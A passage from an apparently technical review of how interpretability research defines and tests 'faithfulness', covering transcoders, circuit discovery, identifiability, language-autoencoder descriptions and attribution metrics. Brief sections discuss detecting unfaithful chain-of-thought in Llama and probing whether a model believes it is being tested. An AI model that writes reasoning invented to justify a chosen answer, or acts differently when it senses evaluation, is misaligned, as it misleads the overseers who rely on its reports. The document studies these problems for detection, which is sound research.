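ReLU keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these two features for each number. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder developed a feature specific to that input:

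$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^{\top} x - b)$$

This feature is active when the input is close to $p$, and it outputs $p$. The original network has no such unit. The feature appears because training penalises the number of active features, and one special feature can replace three general ones on $p$. Olah found that the memorised feature depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty. Repeating $p$ in 5% of the training data was enough to produce it.

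To see how the two computations differ, take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ (illustrative values) and suppose that only the special feature is active near $p$. At $p$ itself, both networks output 1 for each of the first three numbers. Now lower the first input to 0.9. The original outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. The transcoder's feature has an activation of 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so it outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, makes the difference explicit:

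$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposed remedy adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Calculating the full Jacobian would take too much compute in a real model, so he estimates the difference from its effect on random vectors. In the toy model, the added term removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. He describes the study as preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

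Jacobian matching is still a test of inputs and outputs, though a stricter one, applied layer by layer. For example, $|x|$ also equals $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$, which uses one ReLU unit and a direct connection from the input. This has the same Jacobian as the two-unit version wherever the Jacobian is defined, so Jacobian matching cannot distinguish the two versions. Matching Jacobians makes a transcoder respond to small changes as the layer does, which is useful, but it does not identify the parts the layer uses.

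Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the Jacobian comparison to real language models. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely copy a single neuron of the original network scored about as high on their own as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. These other features also changed more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

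A score of 0.3 does not by itself show that the substitute is unfaithful. Olah does not expect a perfect match, because a network that spreads one feature over ten shared neurons has small side effects in its Jacobian that a readable substitute should leave out. But these side effects don't easily explain why the features that copy neurons account for nearly all of the match. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes, so the other features might still predict the effects of larger interventions.

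### A substitute that skips a step

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest version for an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly.

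This match is not evidence about the mechanism, because the correction guarantees it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and measure mechanistic faithfulness by changing internal values and checking whether the two models respond alike. The influence of one feature on another in their graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

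They also noticed a case where their method might hide a step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but inaccurate if the original model does have the chain.

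*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at ICML 2026, shows the failure in a network whose mechanism is known. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

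The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$. If $c$ and $d$ also differ, then $e + f + g + h = 2$ and $i = 1$. If they are equal, the sum is 1 and $i = 0$. Computing the answer therefore takes two steps.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final result directly along with the intermediate values. Disabling the second-layer neuron in the original network destroys the answer, but the transcoder's graph implies that this neuron computes nothing itself. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered both steps.

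This qualifies Olah's argument that a transcoder has limited room to diverge because it must match the model's true state after every layer. He compared this to two sorting programs, which are probably the same program if their memory contents match after each step. The cross-layer transcoder did match the state after each layer, but its second state did not depend on its first. Matching intermediate steps is therefore a useful constraint only if each step must also start from the result of the previous one.

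The training penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, which grows more slowly than the sum of the separate lengths. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total of 4. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer separately or limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write. One practitioner who tried the separate penalty while training on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how activity was distributed across layers.

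The evidence from real models is weaker because nobody knows their true circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders produced conflicting explanations of how the model continues a software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph combined a feature for words about selling with a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Adjusting the verb feature changed "sell" to "selling" and also changed the verb form in an invented licence. This supports the per-layer explanation, but the researchers grant that the cross-layer one could be right. In a preliminary result from two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that wrote more to later layers resembled the model's own neurons less.

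### Circuits that the full model does not use

The problem remains when researchers study the original network instead of a substitute. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers, in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, then pruned them to find a small circuit for each task. A later replication confirmed that the sparse models usually yield smaller circuits than ordinary ones and that the circuits look interpretable, but it also found several reasons to doubt them.

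One task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita ran," with "she" or "he". The replication added a nonsense version where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Predicting ordinary text doesn't require this behavior, so the pruning built the ability from parts that do other things.

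A comparison with the full model's outputs would expose the nonsense circuit, since the pruning rewarded success at the task rather than resemblance to the model. Mueller and colleagues separated these two goals in their benchmark, and this example shows what can go wrong when researchers use only success at the task. Other failures in the replication are harder to detect from outputs. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended equally to all the words, while in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit worked anyway because it kept only values that are large on names and close to zero elsewhere.

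Another task required "him" or "her" to match the first name in a sentence that contained two. All the training prompts paired a male and a female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The replication pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits did well on the training prompts. On prompts where both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. The full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time on these prompts, so it cannot have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender, as many of the pruned circuits did.

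### How many explanations fit one network

Better training might prevent each of these failures. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether the field's criteria single out one explanation at all. They apply the statistical idea of identifiability to explanations. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

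Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with their activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

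They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as (A or B) and not (A and B), or as (A and not B) or (B and not A), which has different intermediate steps. To test for each algorithm, they changed the internal state that supposedly held an intermediate result and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to parts of the network.

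The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

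Some of these figures overstate the problem. The circuit test required only the right answer on XOR's four input combinations, with a little noise. Many of the 85 circuits probably differ only by connections that don't affect the answer, and Wang and colleagues' minimality test would rule out circuits with such connections. The result for the two algorithms is more serious, because the algorithms really do differ and both passed a test that intervenes inside the network. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear with scale should show why.

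They also doubt that a preference for simplicity can settle the matter, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node. They think stricter criteria might help more, and favour requiring an explanation either to account for every internal state of the model, including a causal reason for leaving out whatever it omits, or to pass several independent kinds of test. Perhaps no criterion will be enough. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

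### Is correct prediction on new inputs enough?

A pragmatic response is to stop asking for a unique explanation. It may be enough for an explanation to predict what the model will do, including on inputs unlike those used to find it. Two researchers debated this view in an online discussion of the XOR-and-AND result. One wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the original network disagree, such as values between −1 and 1, because, in their view, faithfulness is about behaviour off-distribution.

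One of the researchers behind the result replied that agreement on new inputs is good evidence of faithfulness, but that faithfulness is a stronger claim. For example, two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Their outputs would match on every input, but their circuits would differ. The critic was content to leave the definition open, but cared about unfaithful circuits only insofar as they lead to wrong predictions about off-distribution behaviour.

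The critic's test would catch several of the failures above. The memorised feature gives wrong outputs just beside the repeated input, and the wrong pronoun circuit fails when both names have the same gender. But it is hard to choose which new inputs to test. A follow-up to Méloux and colleagues' XOR experiment compared circuits that matched an even smaller network on all four standard inputs. When the network was trained without noise, one circuit agreed with it better on slightly noisy inputs, and another agreed better on inputs scaled up to values such as 10. The experiment gave no reason to prefer one kind of input over the other.

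The multiplication example shows that people disagree about which predictions an explanation must get right. If only predictions of outputs from inputs matter, two networks that give the same output for every input need the same explanation, as the implementation invariance axiom requires. But people also want to predict what happens when they change something inside a model. Altering the running total halfway through repeated addition has a different effect from altering a partial product in the school method. Similarly, the cross-layer transcoder's graph wrongly implies that disabling the second-layer neuron is harmless. Anyone who plans to edit a model or monitor one of its internal states needs these predictions to be right, but a bank that must explain a refused loan does not.

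### Testing the explanation inside the original model

The other main response is therefore to still require that an explanation match the mechanism, and to test whether it does by intervening in the original network. In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph from a replacement model showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". An Anthropic team then suppressed that feature in the original model and replaced it with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

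Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, value this test because it can fail independently of the explanation. The feature comes from the substitute but the result comes from the original, so a substitute that misrepresents the computation would tend to predict changes that don't happen. They add that the test is only partly independent, since researchers still use the substitute's features to choose what to change, and that it takes a lot of human work for every prompt.

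Intervention tests can also be too loose to confirm an explanation in detail. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and checked only the direction of the effect. They tried the change at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Most of the much finer predictions from their graphs, about any feature at any layer, remain untested. An intervention can also mislead by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this problem, in which defenders of one method argued, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

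Papers do not always use "faithful" in a way that reflects these distinctions. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) train transcoders for an image generator and use "faithfulness" for how accurately the transcoders reproduce the MLPs' outputs. They test the resulting circuits separately, by changing features during generation and having annotators compare the images without knowing which was which. They do not call this second test a measure of faithfulness, although it bears on the mechanism.

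### When the explanation is a sentence

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, raise the same issue for explanations in English. A copy of a language model turns one of the model's activations into a short written description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the original. In three Claude models, the recovered activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

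Šekrst and Geld argue that this score shows only that a description identifies the activation. Suppose a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the list of words to recover the activation. The claim about softening bad news could then be missing or false without lowering the score much, because the score measures the distance between activations, not what the model does. The score is the sufficiency test applied to a description, except that it tests whether the activation can be recovered instead of the prediction.

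When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions, removing true claims raised the error more than removing false ones, so the score does favour truth to some extent. Šekrst and Geld answer that removing false claims close to the truth also raises the error more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. Neither side has tested claims about what an activation does, and the example about bad news is a thought experiment. The argument shows that the score cannot be used to confirm such claims, but it leaves open how often they are false.

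Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses, and they check their main findings by means other than the reconstruction score. For example, the description at a line break in a rhyming couplet indicated that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence but point out that it came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They propose making such checks routine, and reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that describes what the state does.

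The hardest cases are the ones people most want the tool for, such as finding out whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more or less realistic, steered the model towards and away from awareness of testing, and compared test transcripts with ordinary use. The descriptions changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely registers how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. An intervention can distinguish "believes it is being tested" from "registers an artificial-looking prompt" only if the two descriptions predict different results, and nobody has yet found an experiment where they do.

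## When a claim of faithfulness crosses from one field to another

Most researchers who report a faithfulness score define the test behind it, but usually in the methods section, while the word "faithful" also appears in the abstract and in later papers that cite the result. Readers from another field may then assume that a claim that is correct under the original test also holds under their own field's standard, even though nobody has misreported anything.

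### Two communities with few shared venues

The history of interpretability research in *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) helps explain why the vocabularies differ. NLP researchers were analysing the insides of language models by 2016. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the main NLP conference, ACL, opened an interpretability track in 2020. Olah separately coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which dominated research on explaining image models but faced growing scepticism.

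In 2021 this group turned to language models, where NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, often because they feared that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, so many NLP researchers didn't know the work existed. When NLP researchers found it, some complained publicly that the newcomers had reinvented their tools. "Mechanistic" came to describe a group of people as much as a method. One popular guide counted activation patching (copying internal values from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic, but didn't count the paper it credited with the technique as mechanistic work.

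Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that researchers usually settle disputes about terms by arguing in shared venues, and NLP and circuit researchers had few venues in common. NLP researchers argued about faithfulness during the dispute over attention weights, which was partly about whether an explanation must be faithful by definition. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper distinguishing faithful from plausible explanations appeared at ACL in July 2020, a few months after the first of Olah's articles on circuits. Circuit researchers later called a circuit "faithful" if it performs a task as the full model does. Saphra and Wiegreffe also use the word this way when they summarise circuit research.

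This history explains how the two meanings arose better than it explains why they persist, because researchers who know both literatures still move from one meaning to the other.

### Citing one definition and measuring another

Miller and colleagues do so openly. In a paragraph on explanation in NLP, they cite Jacovi and Goldberg and say they want explanations that reflect the model's "underlying reasoning process". They then say that they measure fidelity, meaning how similar the ablated model's outputs are to the full model's. They don't oversell these scores, since their main finding is that the scores depend heavily on the ablation method. But a reader who remembers only the definition will take a recovered logit difference as evidence about reasoning.

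Anyone who requires mechanistic faithfulness would reject that reading, because a different procedure can give the same outputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates matching what a model computes from matching the algorithm it uses, and treats the first as necessary for the second. Agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence even that a circuit matches what the model computes. If the model computes $x^2$ and a circuit computes $2x$, both output 4 when $x = 2$. A circuit that computes $x^2 + 0.1$ is much closer to the model overall, but would score worse on that input.

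To support a claim about reasoning, a researcher would have to predict an intermediate result and check it inside the original network. One way to check is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal activation from one input into a run on another. In the IOI circuit, some heads supposedly carry the information about which name appears twice. If they do, copying their activations from a sentence that repeats "Mary" into one that repeats "John" should push the model's answer from "Mary" towards "John". This test is much stronger than comparing outputs, but it isn't conclusive. In a tiny network studied by Méloux and colleagues, two different algorithms for XOR both passed it.

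*MechRL* (2026) trains reinforcement learning agents to search for circuits. An agent can get a high faithfulness score with a circuit that is only an artefact of its reward, so the paper adds three checks. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should fail, and the circuit should contain the components that researchers found in earlier studies.

The first two checks are sound additions, but the paper overstates the third. It argues that recovering published circuits shows that the agent has captured the real mechanisms, because people found those circuits without using the agent's reward. But those people also relied on ablation, and Wang and colleagues concluded that their own IOI circuit failed the hardest completeness tests. Agreement with a published circuit is evidence that two searches found the same thing, but it cannot establish more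 about the mechanism than the earlier study did.

### A small error called faithfulness

A transcoder, the readable substitute for an MLP, gives the word another meaning. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs to minimise

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z(x)$ lists its feature activations. They label the first term "faithfulness loss". The second penalises the use of many features. To evaluate a finished transcoder, they put it into the model in place of the MLP and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. The abstract reports that transcoders do at least as well as sparse autoencoders on "faithfulness".

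The paper defines the measure clearly, but the measure compares average losses, so it is loose even as a comparison of outputs. Suppose the original model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 in one text and 0.2 in another, and the modified model gives it 0.2 and 0.5. The average loss is identical, so the transcoder would get a perfect score, although the prediction changed a lot in both texts.

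The larger step comes when Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders to read off circuits. The contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same word position is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here $d_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes to the residual stream and $e_j$ is the vector that determines what activates feature $j$. Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the input, so the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore treat the product as information about the model's general behaviour, which is their main reason for preferring transcoders to sparse autoencoders. They can also calculate from the weights alone which word fragments most strongly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, these include "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Polish surnames.

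However, the fixed connection is a property of the transcoder. It describes the MLP only if the two respond alike across all the inputs the general claim covers, and a small average error on ordinary text does not show that they do. For example, Olah's memorising transcoder reproduced the repeated input but gave wrong outputs for inputs close to it.

A stronger test would change the earlier feature in the original model and compare the effect on the later one with the predicted contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes scores for this comparison, including the correlation between the predicted and measured effects and the average gap between them. These two scores closely resemble faithfulness correlation and infidelity, which are used in feature attribution.

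### A checker that compares an explanation with an explanation

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application for explaining OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to non-specialists. ELIA draws heat maps of influential input words and graphs of internal features, and a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes these pictures in plain language. ELIA's Faithfulness Checker splits each description into claims and checks them against the data behind the picture. It verified 628 of 667 claims (94%), with rates between 86.8% and 100% for the ten kinds of description.

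Eidt and Feldhus define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's process. The checker instead compares the description with ELIA's own analysis, without checking it against OLMo-2, so it tests whether the description is faithful in the way a summary is faithful to its source document. If two attribution methods disagreed about which word in a prompt mattered most, accurate descriptions of both heat maps would pass, and so would an accurate description of a heat map filled with random numbers.

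Some verified claims also go beyond the data. One description attributes the influence of the word "The" to its setting a formal tone. The checker marked this claim as verified because the word's average score, 0.16, was above a threshold of 0.08. That score supports the claim that the word was influential, but not the reason given. Other claims passed because Qwen, acting as fact-checker, judged them plausible or in line with general principles about what early layers do. Eidt and Feldhus restrict these judgements with fixed rules, but an explanation that fits general principles may still be false for this model on this prompt.

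Researchers in feature attribution would not call the descriptions faithful until someone had deleted the named words and measured the effect on OLMo-2. Eidt and Feldhus ran a similar test on the circuits and found that ablating the highest-ranked features and paths changed the output probability much more than ablating random ones. This is evidence that the features matter, but not that the sentences about them are true. Testing the claim about formal tone would mean replacing "The" with an informal opening and checking whether the style of the continuation changes.

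### A citation that adds a test

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* states that researchers often consider a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, citing Hanna and colleagues and Marks and colleagues. However, Hanna and colleagues' test ablates only the edges outside the circuit, so it checks only sufficiency. Marks and colleagues also remove the circuit itself, but they call that test completeness. A reader who relied on the survey would therefore think that Hanna and colleagues' faithful circuits had passed a test of necessity, which their definition does not include.

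The film-review circuit that uses "great" and "funny" but not "love" keeps the whole score, so it is perfectly faithful by Hanna and colleagues' definition. But the survey scores necessity as the share of performance lost when the circuit is ablated, and this circuit scores only 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, because the model still responds to "love".

A researcher who works on rationales would reject the stronger claim because it lacks a comprehensiveness test. The survey's own protocol includes an equivalent test, which ablates the circuit and compares the damage with that from ablating random sets of components of the same size. The survey also warns that strict necessity is hard to achieve because models often have redundant pathways. The mistake is limited to one sentence and its citations, but many newcomers will learn what "faithfulness" means from a survey.

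### Circuits as evidence about a chain of thought

Circuits now also serve as evidence on whether a chain of thought is faithful, which combines the standards of two fields in one claim. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector for reasoning written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It works in four steps:

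1. For each sentence of the reasoning, trace a graph of features in a replacement model and compress the graph into a vector.
2. Make a second vector for the sentence by averaging the original model's activations on its words at one middle layer.
3. Link the sentence vectors into two graphs, one for the circuits and one for the activations.
4. Measure the distance between the two graphs, and flag the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance is large.

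On four datasets, the detector labeled 69% to 78% of the texts correctly. A language model using a detailed scoring guide labeled 53% to 74% of the same texts correctly.

Shen and colleagues define a faithful chain of thought as one that reflects the model's internal reasoning process. But their labels come from people who looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seems invented to justify an answer already chosen. The detector is trained to make the distance small for texts labelled faithful and large for the others, so its accuracy figures measure agreement with human judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude from any test of faithfulness. Both graphs also come from activations, either the model's own or those of its substitute, so the detector never explicitly checks what a sentence claims about how the model reached its answer.

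The circuits contribute to accuracy, which fell by about 10 percentage points on average when Shen and colleagues removed the network that encodes them. But detectors transferred poorly between algebra problems and the other subjects, usually scoring less than half as high as a detector trained on the target subject. This suggests that the distance doesn't measure a general mismatch between text and computation, although mathematical reasoning may also look different inside the model.

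Mechanistic researchers would separately object that the graphs come from a replacement model and need to be checked by intervening in the original. Texts with a known cause, such as those from hint experiments, could satisfy NLP researchers. A detector not trained on such texts should flag the ones that conceal a hint that changed the answer. If it did, and if suppressing the features that led it to flag them also removed the hint's effect in the original model, the claim would have support from both fields.

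### What a paper should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use additive attributions, which divide a prediction into one contribution per feature. They assume that every attribution method makes assumptions. They consider it correct for an attribution to change with the baseline, and they fault researchers who don't state the baseline or who present the result as the only right one.

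Three items specify the question: the model and the exact output to be explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four specify the method: what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error. The last three concern evidence. Authors should check that the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised, report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and name the known failures that might apply.

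One worked example explains a credit model's estimated probability of default using exact Shapley values for 14 columns of data, computed with 1,000 reference records. It includes a warning that the method understates the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because the two are correlated (0.71). A bank could use that warning when it writes reasons for refusing a loan.

The example also reports an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is a squared error, so the attributions typically miss the actual change in default probability by about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The example gives no stability measure, although the checklist requires one. The checklist also accepts any one of several faithfulness metrics, even though these can rank the same attributions in opposite orders. Elsewhere in their survey, Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where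 they disagree, which is the better rule.

Their checklist is a proposal, and it excludes mechanistic interpretability because researchers in that field study what a model computes rather than which features mattered for a prediction. The same idea can be extended to the other two fields, and the table combines it with recommendations from circuit research. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the ablation exactly and reporting worst-case as well as average results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends random comparisons of the same size.

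| What to report | Feature attribution | Rationale or chain of thought | Circuit or replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact output score and the input | The prediction, and whether the model explained is the one in use | The task and prompts, and whether the results come from the original network or a substitute |
| Intervention | The features changed and the values that replaced them | The words deleted or the hint added | The parts ablated, the replacement values and the word positions |
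| Tests in both directions | Deletion and insertion | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Ablating the circuit, and ablating everything else |
| Comparison | A random ranking | The same number of random words | A random circuit of the same size |
| Variation | Scores for individual inputs | Rates for each kind of hint and each judge | Scores for individual prompts, including the worst |
| Check on new cases | Changes of a kind not used to fit the attribution | Edits or hints that the explainer has not seen | Behaviour on prompts that played no part in choosing the circuit |

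The last row matters most when a search method produces many candidates, because the worse of two circuits can get the higher faithfulness score, as Geng and colleagues found.

Some of these items require extra experiments, but naming the test in the abstract takes only a few words. "The IOI circuit is faithful" could become "GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its average logit difference when we replace the output of every attention head outside the circuit with an average and leave the MLPs intact". A rationale researcher would recognise this as a sufficiency result and ask what happens when the circuit is removed. ELIA could similarly report that 94% of the claims in its descriptions match its own analysis of OLMo-2, which leaves open whether that analysis is right about the model.

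## Whether faithfulness is one unfinished concept or several

Even when researchers name the test they used, readers still have to decide how the different tests relate to one another. The tests may be rough measurements of one property, as mercury and digital thermometers both measure temperature, or they may measure different properties that share a name. Shanklin and colleagues, who studied tests of feature attributions and rationales, take a position between these. They argue that faithfulness is a single requirement, but that some details must be filled in according to how the explanation will be used.

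### Tests that put explanations in opposite orders

Their argument starts from a strict kind of disagreement called rank non-equivalence, in which, for some model and input, one test scores explanation A above explanation B and the other scores B above A. Tests that differ only in scale don't qualify. In the four-feature model described earlier, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different attribution first, so every pair of these tests is rank-non-equivalent. The model isn't strange, since dividing its score by 20 gives a valid probability. But the definition requires only one such case, so the proof doesn't show how often the tests disagree in practice.

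To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues describe each test by three choices:

1. Which altered inputs to compare with the original.
2. Which model responses count in the explanation's favour.
3. How to combine the results into one number, usually by averaging.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ for an input $x$ and a model score $s$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

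where $\nu$ is the distribution from which the comparisons $\omega$ come, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments. For infidelity, $\nu$ is the chosen distribution of input changes, $\ell$ is minus the squared gap between the predicted and actual change in the score, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the average. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the text without the rationale, and counts a large drop in the score as favourable. AOPC also counts a large drop as favourable and differs from comprehensiveness only in making several comparisons.

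Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form. The rewritten version had to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original test did. The eight fall into three groups:

| Group | What the tests check | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Attribution values predict or track the changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the identified features changes the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
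| Retained support and invariance | Keeping the identified features keeps the score high, or disturbing the other features leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

PGI, the prediction gap on important features, is the average absolute change in the prediction when a researcher randomly perturbs the highest-ranked features. PGU is the same measure for the remaining features, so a smaller change is better.

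### Three reasons for disagreement

Borrowing from research on measurement in the social sciences, Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why tests of one concept might disagree:

- People disagree about the concept itself, as they do about fairness and privacy.
- People share the concept, but it is too general to test until someone fills in the details for a particular setting.
- People agree on exactly what to measure, but their instruments have different errors.

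They think the second reason fits faithfulness best, though they allow that the three can overlap. They argue against the first because all eight tests rely on the same kind of evidence, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. They argue against the third because their scheme reproduces each test exactly, so the tests differ in the quantity they define and not in how accurately they measure it.

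They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the scheme. Nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it means, and a list of words or numbers leaves that open. The rationale "great, love" could mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words alone are enough to produce it. An attribution of −0.30 for debt could be a prediction of what happens when the debt figure changes, or only a sign that debt ranks above the other features.

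This last argument is the most convincing. The other two are weaker than they look. The eight tests share one kind of evidence partly because the scheme allows no other kind. And a test with its own exact formula can still be used to measure something else. For example, the height of a mercury column and the resistance of a wire are different quantities, but people use both to measure temperature.

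### Do the tests converge?

Different kinds of thermometers are trustworthy because their readings agree. If faithfulness tests all imperfectly measured the same quantity, their scores should also roughly agree.

Tomsett and colleagues checked this on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with one convolutional network. They scored maps from four saliency methods and, as a control, an edge detector that doesn't use the network. The three tests were AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, AOPC with the least relevant removed first, and the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the score change when only that pixel is altered. For each saliency method, they correlated the tests' scores across images.

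| Tests compared | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Sign if the tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | Positive |
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | Negative |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | Negative |
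| AOPC, most relevant first, with two different fillers | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | Positive |

A lower score is better when the least relevant pixels are altered first, so the negative correlation in the second row shows faint agreement. The third row shows conflict, since SHAP maps that did well by one version of AOPC tended to do badly by the other. Some of that conflict may come from the images. If the network's confidence in an image is fragile, altering almost any pixels will lower it, which raises both scores.

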